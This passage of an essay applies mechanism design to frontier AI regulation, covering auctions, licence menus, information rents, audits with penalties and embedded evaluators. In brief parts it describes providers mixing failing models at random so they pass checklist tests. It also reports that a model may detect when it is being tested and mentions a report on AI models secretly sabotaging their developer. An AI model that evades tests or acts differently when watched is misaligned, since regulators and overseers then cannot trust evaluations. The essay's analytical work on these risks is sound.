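Consultants for the National Audit Office estimated that the scheme was responsible for 66% of the four companies' reported reductions in 2002. But the auction price was a poor guide to what cuts cost. A company with a generous baseline could stay in the auction at almost any price because its first tonnes of reductions cost it nothing, so it could be overpaid without lying about its costs. Companies could also choose which operations to enter in the scheme, so they could pick the ones with the easiest targets.

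Because the clock stopped as soon as the bill fit the budget, the government also never found out how many tonnes the companies would have cut at a lower price. The National Audit Office thought that sealed bids, in which each company states how much it would cut at a range of prices, would have given the government better information. It might then have bought slightly fewer tonnes at a much lower price. Officials had feared that sealed bids would discourage companies from taking part.

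They had also planned this auction as the first of three, partly to learn how much the cuts would cost. The National Audit Office suggested that they might have learned the same lessons for less money from a smaller first auction. A regulator trying staged offers could likewise begin with one minor requirement, so that a mistake in the method wouldn't set the terms of the main rule.

### When one owner has several things to sell

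In 2016 and 2017, the US government bought back broadcasting licences from television stations in an auction with falling prices, so that mobile phone companies could use the airwaves. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) found that many stations belonged to owners with more than one. Like the company with factories A and B, such an owner could gain by keeping some stations out of the auction and selling the rest at a higher price.

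Doraszelski and colleagues estimated what each station was worth and simulated the auction with and without this strategy. In the simulations, the strategy raised payments to stations by 13.5% to 42.4%. These figures depend on the estimated values, because outside observers can't otherwise tell whether an owner kept a station out strategically or because it wanted to go on broadcasting.

The Quello Center's *Undesirable Incentives in the Incentive Auction* describes how the government had to fit the remaining stations into fewer channels. This made the auction especially open to the strategy, because if one station stayed on the air, it could matter more which of the others left.

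A fairly small proposed change to the rules would have let an owner keep a station with a low "broadcast volume" (roughly, its reach and the interference it causes) out of the auction only if it also kept out its stations with higher volumes. *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research, estimates that this would have cut the extra payments from strategic bidding by 71 to 89%, if it survived legal challenges. The researchers still considered the auction a success overall.

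### Negotiating the rule itself

In *negotiated rulemaking*, an American agency invites companies and other interested groups to agree on a proposed rule before the usual public process begins. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits, because the people most likely to object would already have consented. Congress passed a law endorsing the method in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996.

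In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) reviewed thirteen years of negotiated rulemaking at all federal agencies and found that it had neither saved time compared with ordinary rulemaking nor prevented lawsuits. Opponents challenged 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules in general. He suggested that formal negotiation can give people more issues to dispute.

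Philip Harter, a leading advocate of negotiated rulemaking, replied in 2000 that participants had found many benefits in the process and that it had been remarkably successful when agencies used it in suitable situations. *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001) responded that Harter's criticisms lacked support and that the method's original promises remained unfulfilled.

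Twelve rules are too few to establish how negotiation affects lawsuits. If half of 12 rules end up in court, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate, and those may be more or less contentious than the rest. The evidence against the claim that negotiation reduces lawsuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases them.

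Neither side measured whether companies revealed their real limits, which matters most here. Lawsuits are ambiguous evidence of this. If a company agrees to a rule and then sues over it, its agreement was a poor guide to what it would accept. But if someone who wasn't in the talks sues, the agency may have learned the participants' limits and invited too few people. An AI regulator that negotiated with developers would want to record whether those who sued had agreed to the rule or had been left out of the talks.

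### What the auctions had that AI regulation lacks

The auctions worked as well as they did because the government could let expensive sellers leave. In the example with four factories, C and D could drop out without harm because a tonne from A does as much good as a tonne from D. But in AI safety, one developer's extra tests don't make up for another developer releasing a dangerous model without testing it, so a safety rule usually has to cover every frontier developer, including the most reluctant.

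That makes each developer hard to replace. The government would have to pay at least £44 a tonne to keep all four factories, and D could hold out for more if it knew the government needed it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so any of them might be in D's position.

The auctions also covered a single good that inspectors could measure. In AI regulation, the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide is probably a day of waiting, but using it would bring back the baseline problem. A developer that already planned to spend 50 days testing a model could offer a 60-day wait and give up only 10 days. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because the developer sets its own schedule. Audits and safety tests would be even harder to compare than days of waiting.

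Finally, both auctions paid the sellers. The UK used a public budget, and in the US the mobile phone companies' bids covered the payments to stations. The National Audit Office traced many of the British scheme's problems to its being voluntary, which meant the government had to pay companies to join. A regulator with legal powers could avoid paying and require companies to report their costs.

But the payment also made the answers informative, because a company that left the auction gave up the money. A regulator without a budget would have to offer something else that a developer loses by refusing, such as faster permission to release a model.

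## Can the offers be designed so that truthful choices pay?

In the two-round example, the low-cost developer often refuses 90 units because it may gain more by waiting for a softer demand. A regulator can change this by attaching a benefit to the strict requirement. It publishes a *menu* of packages, each pairing a requirement with a benefit, and the developer chooses one. With the right packages, developers with different costs gain most from different packages, so a developer's choice reveals its costs.

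A well-designed menu can do at least as well as any series of offers. The regulator could ask each developer which kind it is and promise it the outcome that the offers would have led to, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof about bargaining. Lying would only get the developer an outcome that it could have had under the offers and chose not to take. This is the *revelation principle*, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* traces to papers by Gibbard in 1973 and Myerson in 1979.

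But the regulator has to keep its promise. It averages only 45 units in the two-round game, partly because developers know it will do whatever looks best after a refusal.

The principle also assumes that any developer can tell any lie. *Little Green Lies* (Munro, 2016) studied pollution rules where a firm's true situation limits what it can claim, and gave numerical examples in which schemes that allow some dishonesty do better than truthful ones. AI developers' accounts might similarly let low-cost developers pass for middle-cost ones, and middle-cost developers pass for high-cost ones, but not let low-cost developers pass for high-cost ones. A regulator that wants to be lenient with middle- and high-cost developers could then reserve leniency for those that claim high costs. Middle-cost developers would exaggerate and get it, but low-cost ones couldn't. If the regulator were also lenient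 with developers that claim middling costs, low-cost developers would make that claim and get leniency too.

### A menu for the two developers

Permission is still worth $40 million to either developer. Each unit costs the low-cost developer $0.4 million and the high-cost developer $1 million. The regulator lets each developer choose between 100 units with a reward and 40 units without one.

| Developer | Gain from 100 units plus the reward | Gain from 40 units |
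| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-cost | The reward | $24 million |
| High-cost | The reward minus $60 million | 0 |

The low-cost developer chooses 100 units if the reward is at least $24 million. The high-cost developer stays with 40 units if the reward is at most $60 million. (At exactly $24 million the low-cost developer doesn't care which it gets, so a real regulator would pay slightly more.)

With a reward of $24 million, the regulator averages 70 units, as much as if it had known each developer's limit. A single binding demand of 100 would average 50 and leave the high-cost developer without permission. Since half of the developers take the reward, the average cost is $12 million per developer, or $0.6 million for each of the 20 units gained over the single demand.

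The regulator doesn't need to know the developers' costs exactly. The stricter package requires 60 more units, so a reward of $24 million pays $0.4 million per extra unit, and any developer with lower unit costs will take it. If the regulator misjudged and the low-cost developer's units actually cost $0.5 million each, that developer would choose 40 units instead. A reward of $42 million would allow for errors of that size and still separate the two developers, but it would cost more.

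The $24 million is an *information rent*, the benefit a regulator must leave a low-cost developer to keep it from posing as a high-cost one. A regulator that knew the developer's costs would demand 100 units and pay nothing. The low-cost developer can always take the package of 40 units and keep $24 million, so any menu that includes that package must leave it with at least that much.

The regulator can lower the rent by making the lenient package less attractive to the low-cost developer. Suppose the package requires only 20 units but carries a fee of $20 million. The high-cost developer still breaks even, but the low-cost developer would gain only $12 million by posing as high-cost, so a reward of $12 million is enough. On average, the regulator loses 10 units, saves $6 million in rewards and collects $10 million in fees, so it gains $1.6 million for each unit it gives up.

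A unit costs the high-cost developer only $1 million. If the public values a unit at $1.3 million, it is worth more than it costs, but the regulator does better to forgo it and pay less rent.

The economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out this trade-off in 1982 for a monopolist whose costs could take any value in a range. In their model, the regulator sets a price and a subsidy for each cost the firm might report. Under the best policy, only a firm with the lowest possible cost sells at a price equal to its marginal cost. Any other firm charges more and sells less than would be efficient, which makes it less rewarding for firms with lower costs to exaggerate them. The regulator has to know the demand for the product and how likely each level of cost is, and be able to pay subsidies. An AI regulator would have only a handful of companies from which to guess how common low-cost developers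 are.

### Which rewards could a regulator offer?

Paying large AI companies to be careful would probably be unpopular. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) suggests tax credits or faster review. US drug regulators already give faster review to important medicines. A government could also limit a developer's liability for accidents, or reserve public contracts for developers that accept the stricter package.

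Each of these rewards has drawbacks. Faster approval is possible only where developers need approval, which they don't under the EU's Code. It also can't reward a developer for accepting a longer wait before release, because the two would cancel out. Liability protection costs the government little at first, but accident victims may go uncompensated, and the developer has less reason to worry about dangers that the requirement doesn't mention. Public contracts are worth nothing to a developer that doesn't sell to governments.

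The Code is already something like a menu, since signatories can more easily show compliance with the AI Act. But every signatory of a chapter gets the same benefit for the same measures, so a developer with low compliance costs has no reason to offer more.

### Letting a developer choose how to recover its costs

Laffont and Tirole's menus from the 1980s use the firm's actual spending, which Baron and Myerson's regulator couldn't see. The firm chooses its share of any saving or overrun. An efficient firm prefers a fixed payment because it can keep what it saves, and an inefficient one prefers to have its costs repaid.

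Suppose a set of required safety tests would cost an efficient developer $10 million and an inefficient one $20 million. Either could cut its costs by $4 million with extra effort, but its managers would make that effort only if the developer gained at least $2 million from it. A fixed payment of $18 million would get both developers to run the tests, but the efficient one would have $10 million left after subtracting $6 million for testing and $2 million for the effort.

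The regulator could instead offer a choice between a fixed $9 million and repayment of whatever the tests cost. The efficient developer takes the fixed sum and gains $1 million. The inefficient one would lose $9 million on the fixed sum, so it chooses repayment. If both kinds are equally common, the regulator's average payment falls from $18 million to $14.5 million, although the inefficient developer now has no reason to save money.

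This could work for tests and audits, whose costs appear in a developer's accounts. It would not work for a waiting period, because the main loss is the research the developer would have done in that time, which doesn't appear in the accounts.

### Kwerel's permits, and how a cartel could exploit them

Firms that expect free pollution permits exaggerate their costs so that the regulator will issue more, while firms that expect to pay for permits understate their costs to keep the price down (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019, *Tell the Truth or Not?*). In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel found a way to make these incentives offset each other. In his scheme, which Dasgupta and colleagues describe, the regulator asks all firms for their costs and uses the answers to set a fixed number of tradable permits and a subsidy for each permit that a firm holds but doesn't use.

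Suppose an industry would emit 100 tonnes without regulation. Cutting the first tonne costs about $1, the second $2 and so on. The harm rises in the same way, from $1 for the first tonne emitted to $100 for the hundredth. The best total is 50 tonnes, where cutting one more tonne would cost as much as the harm it prevents. The regulator uses the reported costs to aim for that total, and sets the subsidy equal to the harm from the last tonne it permits.

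| Firms' reports | Permits issued | Subsidy per unused permit | Market price of a permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | 50 | $50 | $50 |
| $20 a tonne too high | 60 | $60 | $60 |
| $20 a tonne too low | 40 | $40 | $60 |

If the firms exaggerate their costs, no one will sell a permit for less than the $60 subsidy. If they understate them, permits become so scarce that firms bid the price up to $60. Permits are cheapest when the reports are true, so a firm that expects the others to be truthful does best to be truthful too.

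That depends on firms competing for permits. Suppose they all form a cartel, exaggerate enough to get 70 permits, and agree not to bid against one another, so that they pay almost nothing. The subsidy is now $70 per unused permit. The firms cut their emissions to 30 tonnes, which costs them $2,450, and collect $2,800 for the 40 permits they don't use. They profit by $350 from a scheme that would have cost them $3,750 if they had competed and told the truth. Exaggerating together wouldn't be enough, because if they still bid against one another, the price would rise as it does in the table.

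Dasgupta and colleagues point out that Kwerel's scheme implicitly requires many firms. It also becomes cumbersome if a tonne from one firm does more harm than a tonne from another, because firms would then face different permit prices and might trade on a black market. They suggest a tax instead. Each firm pays the total damage plus the other firms' costs, adjusted by an amount the firm can't influence. What is cheapest for the firm is then also cheapest for society, so it does best to report truthfully whatever the other firms report. But the government's budget doesn't balance, and they assume that firms can't communicate with one another.

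For small industries, Montero (2008), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, proposed auctioning permits and refunding part of the price. If a single firm made up the whole industry in the example, it would want 100 permits if they were free, about 33 if it had to pay the full price, and 50, the right number, if half the price were refunded. The right share to refund depends on how quickly the harm rises. According to Montero, with the right refund, telling the truth is each firm's best strategy even if firms collude.

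Requate and colleagues tested this auction with 623 students in Malaysia, who played firms in industries of one, two or three firms. The students overstated their emissions when permits were free and understated them when permits were sold at full price. With Montero's refunds, they almost always told the truth. In industries of two or three firms, however, selling permits at full price worked about as well as the refunds, because no single firm could move the price much.

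That is encouraging for a field with few companies. But the students had to report only one number, the regulator knew exactly how much harm each unit of pollution did, and one firm could offset another's extra pollution by polluting less.

### An auction for safer models

Bornstein and colleagues designed their auction specifically for AI:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety and announces a reward for models that beat their rivals.
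2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety, then submits its model by a deadline.
3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and clears the rest for release.
4. It pairs the cleared models at random, and the developer of the safer model in each pair gets the reward.

This is an *all-pay auction*, because developers can't recover what they spent on safety if they lose. With a minimum and no reward, a developer would do just enough to pass. Bornstein and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, every developer that takes part spends more than the minimum requires. The extra amount is

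v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where v is what the reward is worth to the developer and F(v) is its chance of being paired with a developer that values the reward less.

Suppose reaching the minimum costs $10 million, and developers value the reward at anywhere from nothing to $8 million, with every value equally likely. A developer that values it at $4 million spends an extra $1 million, and one that values it at $8 million spends an extra $4 million. The average extra spending is about $1.3 million.

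The paper reports that the contest produces 20% more spending on safety and 15% more participation than a plain minimum. These figures come from calculations based on assumptions about how much developers value release and the reward, and the gains shrink when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive to meet. The plain minimum offered no reward, so some of the gain may come from the extra money rather than the contest. A fairer comparison would give the same money to every developer that met a somewhat higher minimum.

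The auction doesn't reveal the strictest minimum each developer would accept either. In the auction model, a given level of safety costs every developer the same, and each developer privately knows how much it values release and the reward. A developer that expects to earn $3 billion from its AI model and one that expects to earn $20 million will spend the same on safety if they value the reward equally. The regulator learns how much they want the reward, but it could still set the minimum far below what either would accept.

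In the first version of their paper, Bornstein and colleagues left how to measure safety for future work. They suggested that developers could let the regulator test their models or hand over the model weights, with audits and the threat of legal action to deter cheating. In a later version, they cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in which experts grade companies, as evidence that a regulator could score models. They also acknowledge that random pairing can be unfair, because the developer of the second-safest model gets nothing if it is paired with the developer of the safest. To address this, they suggest that the regulator could draw pairs many times or share out the reward by rank, with the middle-ranked developer getting half.

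The later version also tests the assumption that more safety costs more. The researchers trained image classifiers to recognise gender and varied how much of the data came from under-represented racial groups. Raising that share from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unequal errors from 22.6 to 9.4. This fits the assumption, because collecting such data costs money. However, the test covers only one kind of fairness in one fairly small kind of model.

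### Licences that unsafe providers wouldn't want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* instead proposes a scheme in which providers with unsafe models choose to stay out of the market. A provider pays a fee to enter and picks a licence from a menu. The licence limits what the provider may charge, depending on how its model performs in tests.

Suppose the fee is $15 million, and a provider whose model passes can earn up to $250 million. The regulator uses a test that a non-compliant model passes at most 6% of the time. A non-compliant provider can expect to earn at most 6% of $250 million, or $15 million, which is no more than the fee, so it gains nothing by applying. A compliant provider whose model passes half the time can expect to earn up to $125 million. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the rules, because providers that know their models are unsafe have no reason to apply.

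The main theorem says when such a menu can keep out every non-compliant provider and still attract every compliant one. This is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. (The technical condition is that the test results of non-compliant models form a closed, convex set.)

Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a model must score above 75% on each of two tests. One model scores 100% and 60%, another scores 60% and 100%, and both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of them at random averages 80% on both tests and passes, although it has improved neither model. If the regulator rejects those results, it also rejects an honest provider whose single model scores 80% on both.

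The paper suggests two solutions, each with a drawback. A regulator could require the two scores to add up to more than 175, which no mixture of failing models can achieve, but this would reject the honest model with two scores of 80%. Or it could set a minimum for a weighted average of the scores, but then a good result on one test could make up for a bad one on the other. That might be acceptable if the tests measured accuracy on two groups of customers, but it would be dangerous if one measured help with hacking and the other measured help with biological weapons.

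The paper's first experiment confirms the danger of mixtures. A provider combined three prohibited patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted a licence, but one that also prohibited mixtures did not.

The second experiment used photographs of land birds and waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background, which the regulator wanted to discourage. With a fee of 15 and a limit of 250, the licence of a model trained to do well on every group reached the limit, while the model that relied on backgrounds couldn't earn back its fee. In a third, simulated experiment on fairness, a rough measure of unequal treatment kept non-compliant providers out but could also deter borderline ones.

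All this assumes that providers know how good their models are and respond rationally to the odds. A regulator would learn whether a model complies, but not how much stricter a requirement its developer could accept. The licence covers only what a provider sells, so it wouldn't stop a company from using an unlicensed model internally to build the next one.

### Paying private regulators

A government may lack the skill to test frontier models itself. In a *regulatory market*, it sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire private regulators, who check that the companies meet those targets. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay those regulators.

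Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails if companies can see how thorough their regulator is. Companies behave safely under a thorough regulator, which then catches no one and earns no bounty. Regulators therefore stop investing in better tests, which leads companies to stop being careful.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators by default and withdrawing the payment if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In their main example, being thorough costs a regulator 1 and the payment is 1.2. Under a bounty, which is paid only for catching unsafe behaviour, a thorough regulator whose companies behave safely loses 1, while a lax one breaks even. Under the recommended scheme, the thorough regulator gains 0.2, while the lax one catches nobody, loses its payment and gains nothing. If lax regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has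 to exceed the extra cost of being thorough.

This works only when thorough checks deter companies. If companies take risks anyway and thorough regulators catch each of them 60% of the time, a thorough regulator in the model often loses its payment and ends up worse off than a lax one. A larger payment could fix this, but it would also make regulators thorough where the risks are low, slowing companies down for little benefit. In the simulations, some regulators remained lax even with the recommended payments.

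The government also has to find out what the private regulators missed. A government that can't test models well enough to regulate them directly may struggle to do this, although some failures will become obvious after an accident.

### Safety still has to be measurable

All these designs reward developers for something the regulator can measure. The menu works with days of waiting because anyone can count them. If it used hours of safety testing instead, a developer could claim the reward for hours of undemanding tests.

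The AI auction and the licences both push the regulator towards a single score. In the auction, it has to decide which of two models is safer, and Bornstein and colleagues suggest weighting several measures to get one number. The index they cite as an example covers both users' privacy and preparation for extreme risks. A developer could therefore win the reward by improving its privacy protections while its model remained more dangerous than its rival's. A regulator could partly prevent this by requiring a minimum score on each serious danger and using the combined score only to decide who wins the reward. But the licence theorem suggests it would then have to watch for companies that combine several failing models.

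Laffont and Tirole's menu needs reliable accounts instead of a safety score, but it assumes that the regulator can tell whether the developer did the work.

### The same reward may be worth more to a large firm

In the menu example, the reward is worth $24 million to either developer. Suppose the reward is instead permission to release a model eight weeks earlier, which is worth $1 million a week to a small, low-cost developer and $10 million a week to a large, high-cost one. The small developer would get only $8 million for the extra work, so it chooses 40 units. The large one would get $80 million, so it chooses 100. The menu now sorts developers by size, and the regulator wrongly concludes that the small developer has high costs and the large one has low costs.

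Tax credits of a fixed amount would reduce this problem, as long as both developers owe enough tax to use them. A regulator could also offer small developers a longer head start, because it can observe a company's revenue more easily than its compliance costs.

In Bornstein and colleagues' auction, the developer that values the reward more always wins its pair. In the example with rewards worth up to $8 million, a developer at the top of the range gains $4 million on average after its extra spending, while one that values the reward at $2 million gains $0.25 million. Meeting the minimum may cost both developers the same, and it would then take a larger share of a small developer's revenue.

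The licence fee also discourages small firms more than large ones. If the fee is $15 million, a provider that could earn $250 million needs more than a 6% chance of passing the test for the fee to be worth paying. A provider that could earn $20 million needs more than a 75% chance, so it has much more reason to worry about an unlucky draw of test questions. Compliant small firms might stay out, and the regulator could mistake them for unsafe ones.

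Kwerel's scheme has the opposite problem, because it fails when any firm is large enough to move the permit price.

### If the regulator uses a developer's choice against it

The ratchet effect can also undermine a menu. Suppose permission is worth $40 million a year, and once a developer chooses 100 units, the regulator demands 100 units in every later year without a reward. A low-cost developer that chose 100 units would give up the $24 million a year it could gain by choosing 40.

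To persuade the low-cost developer to reveal itself, the regulator has to compensate it upfront for those future gains. If each year's gains count for 0.9 as much as the previous year's, the regulator has to offer $45.6 million when permission runs for two years and about $65 million when it runs for three. But the high-cost developer will also accept 100 units for more than $60 million. It can take the $65 million, lose $60 million in the first year, and refuse the regulator's demand in the second, so the three-year menu no longer separates the two developers. If the regulator had committed to repeating the same menu each year, $24 million a year would have been enough.

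A regulator that saw developers beat the minimum would be tempted to raise it. Bornstein and colleagues' model leaves out this danger because it has only one round. If there were only five or six developers, each would have some reason to spend less so that the minimum stayed low, whereas one developer among hundreds could do little to prevent a rise by holding back. The licences have a similar weakness, because a provider that chooses a licence paying only for excellent test results shows that it could meet a higher standard.

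A contract lasting several years would help, because a developer could sue if the government broke it. But governments may not want to give up the power to tighten safety rules when AI capabilities can change within months. One compromise would let the regulator raise requirements for all developers when outside evidence shows a new danger, but not raise them for a single developer because it chose the stricter package. Developers might still doubt that the regulator had ignored what their choices revealed, because there are so few of them.

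## Which of a developer's claims can be checked?

In the menu example, the regulator could avoid paying the $24 million reward if it could check the developer's costs. How much a regulator can check depends on what the developer claims.

| Claim | What an inspector could examine | What would stay uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending, staffing and dates | Accounts, payroll and computing logs | What the company would have done anyway |
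| Test results | The model, the questions and the scores | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Expected cost of a future rule | Past costs and internal forecasts | What will happen under the rule |
| Willingness to walk away | Contracts, cash and plans to move | What the managers would decide |

Staffing is fairly easy to check. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A regulator could confirm the transfers from payroll and project records. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's staff at about 5,300 at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2% of the total. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to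 the public.) But Anthropic decides what counts as a safety project, and the number of security issues fixed doesn't show how serious they were.

Companies don't always publish the figures that would be easiest to audit. Anthropic left its spending on safety research out of its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company instead said in a blog post that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July had gone to safety. An inspector with the computing logs could check that figure and calculate the share for the rest of the year.

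An inspector can also repeat a developer's tests on the same model, but even a correct score may be a poor measure of the danger. In August, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also warned investors that a model may detect when someone is testing it. Licences tied to test results have these weaknesses too.

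### Why forecasts and threats resist audit

An auditor can't check a developer's claim about what a future rule will cost, because there is no record to compare it with. Even after the rule takes effect, nobody can look up the research that a company would have done during a 60-day wait.

Regulators can catch some lies by reading a company's internal forecasts. If a company told a regulator that a delay would cost $2 billion but told its own board $300 million, it would have to explain the difference. But once companies knew that regulators read their forecasts, they would write fewer of them or write them with the regulator in mind.

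A developer's willingness to walk away is harder still to check, because it depends on a few managers who may never have to make that decision and may not have thought about it. The company's finances are only a rough guide. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company has also signed contracts that oblige it to pay a total of $895.4 billion.

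Bills that large could make a company either more or less willing to refuse a rule, depending on what happens when it refuses. If it would lose permission to operate, it could hardly refuse. But if it could carry on as before while its lawyers fought the rule, the bills would make each day of delay more expensive and give it more reason to fight.

### Audits with penalties

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies a lender that has to pay for an inspection to learn a borrower's true income. In its basic model, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims that it can't pay. A regulator could likewise inspect only the developers that claim high costs, since those are the ones asking for leniency.

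Suppose the regulator demands 100 units from a developer that admits to low costs and 40 from one that claims high costs. A low-cost developer gains $24 million by lying. The regulator inspects one in four of the developers that claim high costs, and an inspection always finds the truth. A liar keeps the $24 million even if caught, but has a one-in-four chance of paying the penalty. To make lying unprofitable, a quarter of the penalty must exceed $24 million, so the penalty must exceed $96 million.

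If the regulator also requires a developer caught lying to carry out the missing 60 units, the developer loses its $24 million gain as well, so a fine of more than $72 million is enough to deter lying.

Inspections cost money, so a regulator might prefer to inspect rarely and punish severely. If it inspected one claim in 100, the penalty would have to exceed $2.4 billion. But raising the penalty above what a company owns has no further effect, because the company can't pay the excess.

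Inspection errors are a bigger problem. Suppose an inspection catches only 80% of liars and wrongly accuses 10% of honest developers. With one inspection for every four claims, the penalty now has to exceed $120 million. An honest high-cost developer has a 2.5% chance of paying it, an expected loss of $3 million. The 40-unit requirement already uses up the whole value of its permission, so this added loss would make it prefer not to take part. To keep it in the scheme, the regulator would have to lower the requirement to just under 37 units.

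Inspecting more or less often doesn't change that $3 million by itself, because the penalty has to rise as inspections become rarer. The honest developer's expected loss is

$24 million × (share of honest developers accused ÷ share of liars caught)

If inspections caught 95% of liars and accused 1% of honest developers, the loss would fall to about $0.25 million. A regulator therefore gains more from improving the accuracy of its inspections than from raising its penalties. Frequent inspections still help small companies, which may survive a $120 million fine that has a 2.5% chance of being imposed, but not a $3 billion fine that has a 0.1% chance.

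In a voluntary scheme, honest developers can avoid the risk by staying out. Suppose the reputational benefit of membership is worth $2 million to a developer. An honest high-cost developer would still lose $1 million on average by joining, so it stays out. An honest low-cost developer joins because it never claims high costs and so is never inspected. The regulator then has only low-cost members and may wrongly conclude that every developer can bear strict rules.

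The White House Accord has no legal penalties, which may have made it easier for all six companies to sign. Without penalties, a company also risks little by exaggerating how well its controls work.

### When silence is bad news

Developers can sometimes prove what they claim. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) worked out what an audience should conclude when someone could prove a claim but stays silent.

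Suppose five developers paid $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 million for outside audits. The regulator knows the five figures but not which developer paid which, and it offers each developer a tax credit equal to its best guess of that developer's bill. If nobody shows a bill, it offers each the average, $30 million. The developers that paid $40 and $50 million do better by showing theirs. The average for the other three is then $20 million, so the developer that paid $30 million shows its bill too. That leaves an average of $15 million, so the developer that paid $20 million shows its bill as well. The regulator can then assume that the remaining developer paid $10 million.

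If developers with high costs can document them, a regulator should treat a developer that doesn't as having low costs. The regulator wouldn't need penalties for this, only a way to recognise forged bills.

The argument fails if disclosure is expensive. If showing the bill revealed trade secrets worth $8 million, the developer that paid $20 million would stay silent, because showing it would gain the developer only $5 million. The regulator could then no longer tell this developer apart from the one that paid $10 million.

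It also fails if the developer may have no results to disclose. Outsiders can't distinguish a developer that never measured a danger from one that measured it and disliked the result. If silence about a test counts against a developer only when the regulator knows the developer ran it, some developers will skip the test. A regulator can prevent this by requiring it.

Finally, the regulator has to know in which direction the developer wants to mislead it. A developer may want regulators to think that a rule is expensive and investors to think that it is cheap, so it may keep quiet because any cost estimate it published would upset one of them. A developer also can't prove that it would go to court over a 41-day wait, so the regulator learns nothing from its silence about the longest wait it would accept.

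Anthropic's S-1 shows how readers interpret a developer's silence. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October 2026 with third-quarter revenue left blank, and some readers suspected the company of hiding bad results. thezvi thought that 26 days after the end of the quarter was too soon to report the figure, and the National Law Review also found an innocent explanation plausible. Growth had in fact slowed, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Anthropic filed its results a week later.

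Under the filing rules, Anthropic's June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November. Such a deadline makes silence easier to interpret, because a company that leaves a blank after it has passed can't say it needs more time. An AI regulator could set a deadline for each document it wants to see.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI then made the same promise. Amodei wrote that by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with them. The other signatories of the White House Accord have promised an outside auditor or evaluator, who need not have the same access.

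METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to the blog Tech Trenches. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI.

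A regulator could use these figures to put a rough upper limit on how much progress a company would lose during a waiting period. If the contributions simply add up, a company that went back to last year's level of AI help for 60 days would lose about 24 days of progress, or 11 to 32 days using METR's lowest and highest estimates. The real loss should be smaller, because a waiting period bars only the newest model and the company could keep using the previous one. This calculation is crude, but it is based on an outsider's measurement instead of the developer's claims.

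The public can't check how METR reached its estimate. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

METR had faced similar limits when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage, in which an AI model secretly works against the company. METR saw an unredacted draft of an internal review, sample data from safety tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions behind METR's assessment, but it couldn't publish the answers. A regulator without a legal right to the unredacted evidence would know little more than any other reader.

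thezvi complains that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. The worry has some basis. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

Embedded evaluators could check whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one. The company exempts safety research from the wait, so someone has to decide which projects qualify, and Amodei suggested that an evaluator could do this. But, as Tech Trenches points out, he did not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which projects used the model.

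An evaluator with access like an employee's might also hear managers discuss whether they would sue over a 60-day rule. Telling a regulator would be a mistake, even if the contract allowed it, because managers would stop talking freely in front of evaluators, who would probably hear less about dangers too.

### Information the EU can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents and information the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. If these are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million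 if that is more.

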